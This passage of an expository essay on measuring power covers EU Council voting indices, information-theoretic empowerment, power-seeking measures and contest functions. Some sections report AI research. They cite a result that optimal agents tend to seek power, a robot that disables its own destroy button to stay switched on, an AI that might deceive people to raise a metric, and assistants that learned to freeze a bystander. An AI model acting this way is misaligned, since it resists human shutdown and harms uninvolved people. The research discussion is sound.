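Germany is against in all 15 divisions, so it gains 15 decisive positions. The United Kingdom is against in five and in favour in ten, so it loses a net five, as do France and Italy. Most other members lose more. The United Kingdom's ψ falls by about 0.25%, but the sum of all members' ψ falls by about 0.81%, so its share rises. These changes are too small to matter much in practice, but a reader who saw only the shares would wrongly conclude that three of the four largest members had gained power.

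A member's share of power can rise even as its absolute power falls. Felsenthal and Machover report that all ten existing members of the European Community lost absolute power when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. Ireland and Denmark lost much less than the others, so their shares rose.

Enlargement also made the Council less able to act, even though the threshold stayed at about 71% of the votes from 1958 to 1995. *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty* (Baldwin and Widgrén 2004) calculates the probability that a randomly selected proposal would pass, which is Coleman's power to act. It fell from 21.9% with six members to 7.8% with 15. When many members vote at random, the share of yes votes is usually close to half, so a 71% threshold becomes harder to reach as the membership grows. For 27 members under the Nice rules, the probability was only 2.1%.

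Governments agreed on a replacement for the Nice rules in 2004 and confirmed it in June 2007, to take effect between 2014 and 2017. A proposal would need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. Baldwin and Widgrén put the probability of passage under the 2004 version at 12.9%, about six times as high as under Nice. These probabilities are better read as a sign of how hard negotiations will be. They don't forecast how many proposals will fail, because governments usually negotiate until a proposal has enough support before they vote on it.

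Felsenthal and Machover (2007), in *Analysis of QM Rule Adopted by the Council of the European Union*, compared the two rules for each of the 27 members of the time, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia. Four of the members show the range of results:

| Member | ψ, Nice | ψ, 2007 rule | Share, Nice | Share, 2007 rule | Power to prevent, Nice | Power to prevent, 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
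| Germany | 0.033 | 0.200 | 7.8% | 11.6% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Poland | 0.031 | 0.098 | 7.4% | 5.7% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Hungary | 0.015 | 0.047 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Malta | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

All 27 members gained absolute power. Hungary's ψ grew the least, roughly tripling, and Malta's grew the most, rising almost sevenfold. The sensitivity of the rule rose by a factor of about 4.1, from 0.42 to 1.72, so the 15 members whose ψ grew by a smaller factor lost share. These included Spain, Poland, Hungary and the Netherlands. Every member except Malta lost some power to prevent action.

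Baldwin and Widgrén identified winners and losers from shares alone, and concluded that the four largest members would gain at the expense of Spain and Poland. They reported separately that the Council would find it much easier to act, but did not combine this result with the members' shares. Spain and Poland became more than three times as likely to be decisive, and their normalized Banzhaf shares fell because the total grew even faster.

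Shares can still matter. If Poland mostly uses its vote to bargain over a fixed budget, its share may be what counts, and that fell by nearly a quarter. Its power to block legislation fell by half, while its power to initiate legislation rose, by the formula above, from about 1.6% under Nice to 5.6% under the 2007 rule. Felsenthal and Machover observe that politicians care mostly about blocking and about their country's standing relative to others of similar size. Baldwin and Widgrén say they used the normalized index in 2003 to correctly predict that governments would reject an earlier draft of the rule. One successful prediction is weak evidence, but it fits the view that governments negotiate over shares even when absolute levels would better measure what they can get done.

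The new rule made the Council more unequal, raising the four largest members' combined share from 31% to 38%. But it didn't let a smaller group pass laws, since the minimum rose from 14 members to 15. By the definition used here, this growth favoured the largest members without concentrating the power to legislate.

### When the weights grow

The rules changed in the European cases, but economic growth more often changes the weights, for example when votes follow shareholdings or financial contributions. Suppose three shareholders have 4, 3 and 2 votes and a proposal needs 5. As in Napel's council of three, any two can pass it and none can alone, so ψ is 1/2 for each. If the company then issues shares so that they have 40, 30 and 20 votes and a proposal needs 50, the same pairs win and ψ is still 1/2 for each.

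The unnormalized measure therefore doesn't change under even growth either. Calling ψ "absolute" can mislead, because although ψ isn't divided by the voters' total power, it depends only on which coalitions win.

Suppose instead that the holdings grow to 60, 30 and 20. The total is now 110, so a majority needs 56. The first shareholder can pass anything alone, and the other two together have only 50. The first shareholder's ψ rises to 1 and the others' falls to zero, so they have no power over the company's decisions, although each has ten times as many votes as at the start.

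The loss of power comes abruptly. If the other two hold 30 and 20 votes and the first shareholder's holding grows past theirs, with a simple majority required throughout, the values are:

| First shareholder's votes | Votes needed | ψ of the first | ψ of each of the others | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 51 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 51 | 51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the largest of three shareholders, with holdings of 4, 3 and 2 votes, gains two more votes, the three go from having equal power to the largest deciding everything. A Herfindahl index of the holdings rises only from 0.36 to 0.40. The Banzhaf measure detects this kind of concentration well because it depends on what the holdings can do under the voting rule. Its normalized form detects it too, with the shares going from a third each to 1, 0 and 0. The unnormalized form also shows that the first shareholder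 gains 1/2 while the other two lose 1/2 each, so sensitivity, the sum of the three values, falls from 1.5 to 1. The change is therefore not a simple transfer of a fixed total.

Neither form of the Banzhaf measure captures what a decision can accomplish. The three shareholders might own a market stall or a railway, but ψ is 1/2 for each as long as any two can outvote the third. Coleman's power of a collectivity to act has the same limitation because it measures only how often proposals pass. A council that can pass any proposal gets the same score whether it is rich or has no money to carry its proposals out. Measures of what an agent can bring about address this directly, but it is simpler to weight each decision by what depends on it.

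### Weighting decisions by their stakes

Felsenthal and Machover describe a thought experiment that relates ψ to the money at stake in a vote. You will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if the bill fails. You know the voting rule but nothing about how the members will vote. One member offers to sell you the right to cast their vote. If you buy it and vote yes, your expected payoff rises by ψ times £1 million, so this is the most you should pay. In the seven-voter council, a vote is worth £15,625 to you under unanimity and £312,500 under majority rule.

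The same calculation gives a measure that grows when decisions become more important:

stake-weighted power = sum over all decisions of (ψ on that decision × stake in it)

For example, suppose three villagers set the village hall's opening hours by majority vote, but one of them, the largest landowner, alone decides how to use the water from a dam. Each villager stands to gain or lose £100 from the opening hours and £10,000 from the water. A smallholder's ψ is 1/2 on the hall and zero on the water, averaging 1/4. The landowner's ψ averages 3/4, which makes the landowner seem three times as powerful. If we instead multiply each ψ by the stake and add the results, the smallholder has 1/2 × £100 = £50 and the landowner has £50 + £10,000 = £10,050, about 200 times as much.

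If every stake then rises tenfold, the smallholder's figure rises to £500 and the landowner's to £100,500. The measure now reflects the growth and still shows that the smallholder has almost no say over anything important. Dividing both figures by their sum would remove the growth again, just as normalizing ψ does.

The voting rule doesn't specify the stakes, so someone has to estimate what each decision is worth to each person. Sums of money are an imperfect guide, because £100 may matter far more to a smallholder than to a landowner. Felsenthal and Machover leave payoffs out of ψ because two people can have the same power to affect a bill even if one gains from it and the other is harmed.

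A stake may also be high because people have more to lose. Suppose the three villagers acquire the right to seize one another's land by majority vote. Each smallholder's vote becomes much more valuable, because being outvoted could now mean losing a farm. Stake-weighted power rises for everyone, but a smallholder who used to farm in safety has hardly gained. A rise in this measure is good evidence of empowerment only if people can also use the vote to obtain something they couldn't have had before.

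### Whether voters behave like coins

ψ is a probability only if voters choose yes or no independently and with equal chances. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that assumption against election results. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the winner would almost always have less than 50.1% of the vote. Larger electorates would produce even closer elections, with the percentage margin shrinking in proportion to the square root of the number of voters.

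Gelman and colleagues looked at the winning margins in every American state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the margin varies with a power of the number of voters. If votes were coin tosses, the exponent would be −0.5, and if margins didn't depend on the size of the electorate, it would be zero. The best fit was −0.16. They also studied state legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe, and every exponent was closer to zero than to −0.5.

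The reason is that a recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole state or country, so voters move together and the errors don't cancel out as they do with coin tosses. To check this explanation, the researchers removed the national swings from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random among the states. The margins then shrank almost exactly as coin tossing predicts, with an exponent of −0.494.

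Penrose's *square-root rule* for bodies like the EU Council assumes random voting, under which a citizen's chance of deciding a national election is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population. If one country has 100 times as many voters as another, each of its voters has a tenth of the chance. The rule therefore makes each government's ψ proportional to the square root of its population, to give all EU citizens equal influence. But evidence from real elections suggests that a voter's chance falls almost in proportion to the number of voters. Gelman and colleagues conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair and that the square-root rule gives people in large countries too little influence.

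Felsenthal and Machover had answered a broader version of this objection a year earlier. They argued that ψ describes the power a rule gives a member and isn't meant to predict how the member will use it. They compared equal voting power with equality before the law, which doesn't promise equal success. People who write a constitution can't know which disputes or alliances will arise decades later, so they should ignore the current ones and treat every division as equally likely.

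The reply works for a question like whether Luxembourg's single vote in 1958 could ever matter. It works less well for the square-root rule, which depends on how often large electorates split almost evenly. That is an empirical question, and the election results count against the rule. Napel says the rule's force depends on whether one believes, or chooses to believe, that voters are independent and equally likely to take either side.

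The assumption about how people vote also affects whether power has grown. Suppose the seven voters still decide independently, but each has a 90% chance of voting yes. Under unanimity, each is decisive when the other six all vote yes, which has probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Under majority rule, each is decisive when the other six split evenly, which has probability 20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1.5%. Switching from unanimity to majority rule therefore cuts each voter's power to about a thirty-sixth, whereas it multiplies that power by 20 if everyone votes by coin toss.

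This concern applies to the Council, where most proposals have wide support by the time of the formal vote. The finding that all 27 members gained power in 2007 holds for random votes and might not hold for those proposals. Felsenthal and Machover respond that the formal vote follows many informal ones, which governments conduct with the voting rule in mind. Support is presumably less certain early in that process, so coin tossing may be a better approximation then, but they give no data on how good it is.

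The growth disappears if ignorance is represented differently. Suppose all seven voters have the same unknown probability of voting yes, with every value from zero to one equally likely. Each voter's chance of being decisive is then 1/7 under both unanimity and majority rule. The voters' chances add up to one under any rule, because the chance that a proposal passes rises from zero to one as the probability of a yes vote does. At each probability, the sum of the voters' chances of being decisive equals the rate of that rise, so the sum averages one over the whole range.

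The mathematician Philip Straffin proposed this model, and the probabilities it produces are the values of the Shapley–Shubik index. Machover accepts that the model measures influence but denies that it represents ignorance, because it makes voters behave like clones of one another. It does, but independence is also an assumption about voters, and it is false in large electorates. Whether a group's total power can grow or stays fixed therefore depends on how one expects its members' votes to be related. Anyone who claims that a rule change has empowered everyone should say how they assume the votes are related.

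In the shareholders' case, the holders of 30 and 20 votes lose power whatever probabilities one assigns to the combinations of votes. Once the first shareholder has 60 of the 110 votes, no combination makes either of them decisive, so their chance of being decisive is zero.

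## Measuring capacity to act

To find out whether people can do more than before, one has to measure what they can bring about. Voting measures such as Banzhaf's and Coleman's don't measure what a group's decisions can accomplish. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed several ways to measure what an *agent* can bring about, where an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, an animal or a robot. None of their measures divides by a total, so every agent's score can rise at once.

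### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a single measure that covered the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Having more of any of these gives an agent more options. Counting the actions an agent can take isn't enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore borrowed from information theory, which studies how much information a sender can transmit to a receiver. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later perceptions as the message received.

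empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the state of the agent's sensors when the sequence ends, and I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The mutual information depends on p(a), which is how often the agent takes each sequence. Empowerment is the highest mutual information that any choice of p(a) would give, so it measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

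A working light switch gives its user one bit of empowerment. If faulty wiring leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, the switch gives 0.53 bits, and if the wire is cut it gives none. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Eight reachable states give three bits, and each doubling adds one more. A new bridge therefore raises the empowerment of everyone on the riverbank, although it leaves their total liberty, in Steiner's sense, unchanged.

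Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues mention a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, it adds nothing to your empowerment. This restriction suits a robot deciding what to do next, but it is awkward for measuring influence, because a factory owner can ruin a village downriver without hearing about it. A researcher can choose a different set of effects to count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a version in which a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that matter to the agent.

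In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that an agent's empowerment can be calculated without knowing what the agent wants. They note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. The same formula applies to any agent, so it could in principle be used to compare organisms with quite different bodies.

### Options that serve no goal

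Ignoring goals also means that useless options count as much as useful ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct a case with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can set up the person's surroundings in either of two ways:

- The person gets a board of seven switches that do nothing useful, and all four goals are out of reach. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits.
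- The switches are frozen, and the person can reach any one of the four goals, at any of the three steps, or none. That makes 13 possible sequences, or about 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless switchboard. The case is artificial, but the two kinds of measure also differ when there are no useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. They ranked the 50 states of each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by how attainable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

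Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure called POWER that includes goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. For each reward function, they work out the best total reward the agent could achieve from its current state, then average the results over many reward functions:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward in the current state)

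The measure subtracts the reward for the agent's current state because the agent can't affect it. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent looks far ahead.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With k states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1).

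Turner and colleagues developed POWER to examine the claim that intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They also point out that POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to sit in a dead end, an agent in the dead end has the most POWER. Anyone who uses the measure must therefore decide which goals to include. Empowerment also involves such a decision, because it counts every perceptible difference as equally worth controlling.

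### The same growth on three scales

Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, can each reach 8 states, and later Ana can reach 64 and Ben 16. For POWER, suppose also that they can reach any of their states in one step and stay there, and that rewards are random as above. The table shows the change on three scales.

| Scale | Each at the start | Ana later | Ben later | Ben's share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
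| States within reach | 8 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| Empowerment, in bits | 3 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| POWER | 0.889 | 0.985 | 0.941 | 49% |

Both have gained on every scale, because all three measures rise with the number of states within reach. But Ben's share has fallen from 50% to 20%, 40% or about 49%, depending on the scale.

Even whether a share rises or falls can depend on the unit. If Ben starts with 4 states and Ana with 64, and they later reach 16 and 512, Ben's share of the bits rises from 25% to 31% while his share of the states falls from 6% to 3%. Someone who wanted to show that Ben was catching up or falling behind could do so just by choosing the unit.

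*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as relative to a time horizon and a convention about how finely to distinguish states. Both choices affect shares. Suppose we look twice as far ahead, and at the second step Ana can again choose from 64 states and Ben from 16. Ana then has 4,096 possible sequences of states and Ben has 256. Ben's share falls from 20% to 6% if we count sequences, but stays at 40% if we count bits. Suppose instead that we keep the original horizon but start counting whether each person's lamp is on. That doubles their states to 128 and 32, which leaves Ben's share of the states at 20% but raises his share of the bits from 40% to 42%. Whether we measure in states or bits, one of the two changes alters Ben's share.

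Shares of seats don't have this problem, because the voting rule fixes what a seat can do, but nothing similar fixes the unit for capacity to act. A claim that someone's share of that capacity has fallen therefore means little without the scale, the time horizon and the list of outcomes that count. The claim that both Ana and Ben have gained also depends on the time horizon and the list, but not on whether one counts states or bits.

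### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose building AI systems that try to increase people's power without guessing what they want. Their metric estimates how many different goals a person could reach, allowing for the person's mistakes and for what other people do:

power = log₂ of the sum over goals of (probability of reaching the goal)^ζ

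A goal is any set of states a person might want the world to be in. For each goal, a model predicts how the person would act to pursue it and how likely those actions are to succeed. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than one, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, makes four goals reachable with probability 1/2 each. Squaring these probabilities and adding them gives 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

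The model also assumes that people make mistakes, which limits how many options are useful. Suppose someone faces a panel of buttons, each leading to a different goal, and is 20 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one:

| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Empowerment, in bits | Heitzig–Potham power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
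| 100 | 17% | 6.6 | 1.5 |

By this metric, 19 buttons are best for this person, and 100 are worse than four. Empowerment keeps rising as buttons are added because it doesn't account for such mistakes. It also wouldn't change if someone secretly swapped all the labels, since the buttons would still lead to the same set of outcomes. But the person would press the wrong button every time, so the Heitzig–Potham metric would fall.

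The model assumes that each person acts on fixed expectations about what others will do, based partly on social norms. It then calculates the person's chance of success from its own prediction of what the others will do. A visitor who expects traffic on the left in a country that drives on the right will reach few of her goals, however good the roads are. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI system that maximized the metric might deceive people about one another if false beliefs made them cooperate better.

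### Adding up people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. The revised metric makes goals that take longer to reach count for less, and combines individuals' power I into one figure P:

P = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When ξ = 1, each person adds to a sum 1 divided by the number of goals they can reliably reach, and a smaller sum means a higher P. If Ana and Ben can reach 8 goals each, the sum is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, and P is 2 bits. If they can reach 64 and 16, the sum is 5/64, and P is about 3.7 bits. If Ben had instead dropped to 4 goals, his term alone would be 1/4, so P would fall below 2 bits however much Ana gained, even if their total capacity grew.

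The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. No gain to one other person who had at least two options can offset the loss of that choice, but gains to several people can. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is 1.5. If one is left with a single option and the other two rise to eight each, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper states more generally that the loss outweighs any gains by k others who start with two options each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains by a million such others would require ξ to be about 20.

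P also falls when the population grows. If two more people with 8 goals each joined Ana and Ben at the start, P would drop from 2 bits to 1, although nobody had lost anything. P is therefore better for comparing different futures for the same people than for comparing societies of different sizes. Further terms penalize power that is uncertain or uneven over time.

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated one person from a goal. The robot, which didn't know the goal, learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The idea can therefore work in a very simple case, but a test with only one person can't show how the method handles inequality.

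The metric counts only the power of humans. Heitzig and Potham mention a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. People's power rises, but the robot's may rise more. They consider it debatable whether that is a problem if people gain as well. Their answer depends on what the robot could do with its lead. They leave the question of how much power people have over one another for future work, so a high score doesn't rule out a society in which one person could disempower the rest.

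### When helping one person harms another

An AI assistant that works for one person can leave somebody else with fewer options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, and when they arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere.

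The researchers trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, with its value when the assistant moved at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

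| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. The ability to freeze the bystander strongly affected assistants that inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to prevent them. The assistants that maximized empowerment already assumed in their calculations that the bystander moved randomly, so they had less reason to freeze it.

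Other harms were more accidental. Some assistants pushed a box toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that didn't help the user.

That last case depends on the baseline, which is an assistant that moves boxes at random. Such an assistant will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so one that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, whereas a person blocked every day would probably complain or find another route. The experiments show that helping one person can unintentionally reduce another's capacity,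 but they can't establish how common this is outside a grid.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 106 layouts where an assistant trained to maximize only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. In 52% of them, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

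The bystander's share of the pair's empowerment would not have been enough to detect the harm. That share falls when an assistant blocks the bystander, but Ben's share also fell when both he and Ana had gained. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the bystander's own level of empowerment.

### Options that someone else can withdraw

A rising level can still mislead if the new options depend on somebody's permission. Suppose the states that Ana and Ben can reach are places, and Ben reaches his 8 places by a public ferry. Ana then builds a toll-free bridge, and the ferry closes for lack of passengers. Ben can now reach 16 places, but 12 of them are across the bridge, which Ana can close whenever she likes. His empowerment has risen from 3 bits to 4. If Ana closed the bridge, he could reach only 4 places, or 2 bits, which is less than he started with.

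Whether the 12 places count depends on how Ana is assumed to behave. If she always keeps the bridge open, Ben has 4 bits. If she closes it at random one day in ten and Ben knows each morning whether it is open, he has 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 bits on average. In the worst case, where she closes the bridge, he has 2 bits.

Standard empowerment depends on how other agents actually behave. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with another agent lowers an agent's empowerment when it can't accurately predict what the other will do. Ben therefore loses empowerment if Ana is erratic, but not if she is reliably generous. Philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, would object that Ben is at her mercy even when she is generous. They regard a slave with a kind master as unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

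The objection matters in practice because Ana may benefit from owning the bridge without ever closing it. She could keep it open on condition that Ben votes as she tells him. The measure shows his loss only if it counts his vote as one of the outcomes. If only places count, he still has 4 bits. If his two possible votes also count, he can combine either vote with the 4 places on his own side, but only Ana's preferred vote with the 12 across the bridge. That gives him 20 combinations, compared with 32 if his access were unconditional.

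Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric takes a middle course by assuming that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out by a binding commitment, but scoring their chances of success using what the robot will actually do. If Ana were the robot, Ben would plan as though she might close the bridge, so he would make poor use of it and have less power. A binding promise to keep it open would raise his score, which gives the robot a reason to make such promises. But if Ben crossed out of habit, the metric would count the places on the far side even without a promise.

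Counting such options in full can give a powerful helper a reason to make itself impossible to remove. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most assumptions it disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently take away the power its help gives people. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless its help adds too much to their power. The robot therefore has more reason to stop people from switching it off when they depend on it more. To reduce such dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will one day start acting at random, or even against people's power.

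A better test is to let one party at a time withdraw its cooperation. Almost everything people do depends on others, so if we assumed that everyone did their worst, nobody would have much power at all. If the ferry were still running and served all 16 places, Ben would keep his 4 bits unless Ana and the ferry owner acted together against him. With only the bridge, he has 4 bits if Ana cooperates and 2 if she doesn't. Both figures are worth reporting, since the first describes what he can do today and the second describes what he can do against her wishes. By the second figure, Ben has less power than before, although his options have doubled.

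### A score for whole societies

Nobody can list all the states that a whole society could bring about, so historians use indirect evidence. In *The Measure of Civilization*, the historian Ian Morris (2013) compares societies by four traits: energy capture, social organization, war-making capacity and information technology. His index of these traits measures social development, by which he means a society's ability to get things done. According to the book's page at Princeton University Press, he adapted the method from the United Nations' measurement of human development.

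In Morris's chapter *Growth* (2019), the total runs from 1 to 1,000 points. Each trait contributes up to 250 points, the score of the leading region in 2000. Energy capture is the energy people obtain per head from all sources, including food, fuel and animals. The size of the largest city stands in for social organization. A society whose largest city had a tenth as many people as the largest city in 2000 would get 25 points for organization.

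Dividing by a fixed value from the year 2000 isn't normalization in the sense used here, because every region's score can still rise at once. The index shows very large growth. The Hoover Institution's charts of Morris's estimates (2023) put peak energy capture below 35,000 kilocalories per person per day in every period up to 1500. For the period up to 2000, the scale runs to 250,000.

Giving the four traits equal weight is a judgment, and it doesn't give them equal influence in every period. Suppose one trait has grown tenfold since some ancient date and another a thousandfold. If both score 250 in the year 2000, they scored 25 and 0.25 at the ancient date, so the trait that grew less supplied 99% of their combined points. In Morris's index, energy capture is the slower-growing trait, and it accounts for most of the score of ancient societies. Using logarithms would change the balance,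 just as it changed Ben's share.

The choice of weights matters less when traits rise and fall together, because different weights then produce similar rankings. Researchers compiling Seshat, a databank on past societies, examined nine characteristics, including population, economic sophistication and administrative capacity. ProSocial World (2017) reports that these were so highly correlated that a single dimension could summarize them. When traits are this closely correlated, a single number can reasonably summarize how much a society can do, although the size of the gaps between societies still depends on the scale.

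War-making capacity fits poorly with the index's other traits because the value of an army depends on the armies it may have to fight. A society that captures more energy, by contrast, can heat more homes whatever its neighbours do. The index therefore combines a capacity that every society can gain with one that matters mostly relative to other societies.

Morris's traits also describe a society as a whole, so they don't show who controls its capacities. Average energy per person can rise while most households get no more than before. A large city may be evidence of good organization even if its rulers forced people to live there. The first Mesopotamian states would score higher on Morris's index than the societies before them, even if Michael Mann is right that most of their inhabitants had lost the ability to leave.

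## When shares decide outcomes and when levels do

If two hostile armies both double in size, whether either gains an advantage depends on how army sizes translate into chances of winning. Economists have two standard formulas for this, which imply different effects of growth.

### Contests

A *contest success function* is a formula that turns rivals' resources into their chances of winning. The resources can be soldiers, lawyers' hours or campaign money, and the result can also stand for the fraction of a prize that each side ends up with. Gordon Tullock, who studied how firms spend money to win privileges from governments, used the *ratio form* in 1980. If two sides commit C₁ and C₂, then

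first side's chance = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

The exponent m sets how strongly an advantage in power affects the chance of winning. If m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total power, so a side with 60 units against 40 wins 60% of the time, and so does a side with 600 against 400.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the outcome could instead depend on the gap between the two sides. His *difference form* is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

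first side's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (C₁ − C₂)))

Here k sets how much each unit of the gap counts. With k = 0.05, a lead of 60 to 40 gives the stronger side a 73% chance of winning. If both sides double, the gap grows from 20 to 40 and the chance rises to 88%, although neither side's share has changed.

| Holdings | First side's share | Chance, ratio form (m = 1) | Chance, difference form (k = 0.05) |
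|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 120 and 80 | 60% | 60% | 88% |
| 600 and 400 | 60% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 160 and 140 | 53% | 53% | 73% |

In the last row, each side has gained 100 units since the start. The weaker side is better off under the ratio form and no better off under the difference form.

Even where only shares matter, a side's chance of winning can differ from its share. Under the ratio form, a side with 60 against 40 has a 60% chance of winning when m = 1, 69% when m = 2 and 77% when m = 3, and its chance approaches 100% as m grows. An index of shares would show 60 and 40 whatever the value of m.

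*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives both forms from axioms. Both forms require that the sides' chances of winning sum to one, that more effort improves a side's chance, that the contestants' names don't matter, and that a contest between any two sides doesn't depend on what third parties do. The ratio form follows if the chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, and the difference form follows if they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these last two axioms scale invariance and translation invariance. The Gini and Herfindahl indices are also scale invariant, so anyone who uses them to judge who would win a conflict is assuming that the ratio form, or something close to it, holds.

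*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains how the two forms can also be derived from assumptions about luck. Suppose the side that performs better wins. If luck multiplies each side's effort by a random factor with a suitable distribution, the result is the ratio form, while if luck adds a random amount to each side's effort, the result can be the difference form.

Growth helps the stronger side when the effects of chance don't grow along with resources. For example, a storm might hit two fleets, one with 60 ships and the other with 40. If it sinks a random fraction of each fleet, doubling both fleets doesn't change the larger one's chance of staying ahead. But if it sinks between 0 and 30 ships in each fleet, regardless of fleet size, the larger fleet may end up behind, with 30 ships against 40. After both fleets double, the larger one is sure to stay ahead, because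 its worst outcome is 90 ships against 80.

The calculation assumes that each unit counts for as much after the growth as before. If twice as many soldiers crowd onto the same narrow front and each matters half as much, k falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and the stronger side's chance stays at 73%.

### Giving up, arming and drawing

The two forms also differ in what happens to a side that commits nothing. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to any opponent who commits anything. Under the difference form with k = 0.05, it has a 12% chance of winning against 40 units but only 2% against 80. Its share of the resources is zero in both cases, so only the opponent's level accounts for the drop. Hirshleifer thought it realistic that a side which surrenders would keep something, because finding and extracting the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists.

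He expected the ratio form to suit battles with an open field, full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted.

The difference form also allows peace. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and each side values the prize at 100. If neither side arms, they split the prize. The first unit of effort would gain a side about 1 and cost 1, so neither has a reason to start. If the prize grows to 200 for both, the first unit gains about 2 and still costs 1, so each side has a reason to arm even though neither side's share has changed. Under the ratio form with the same costs, peace is never stable, because the smallest effort against an unarmed rival wins the whole prize.

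Some contests have no winner. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio form with an extra constant s for the chance of a draw:

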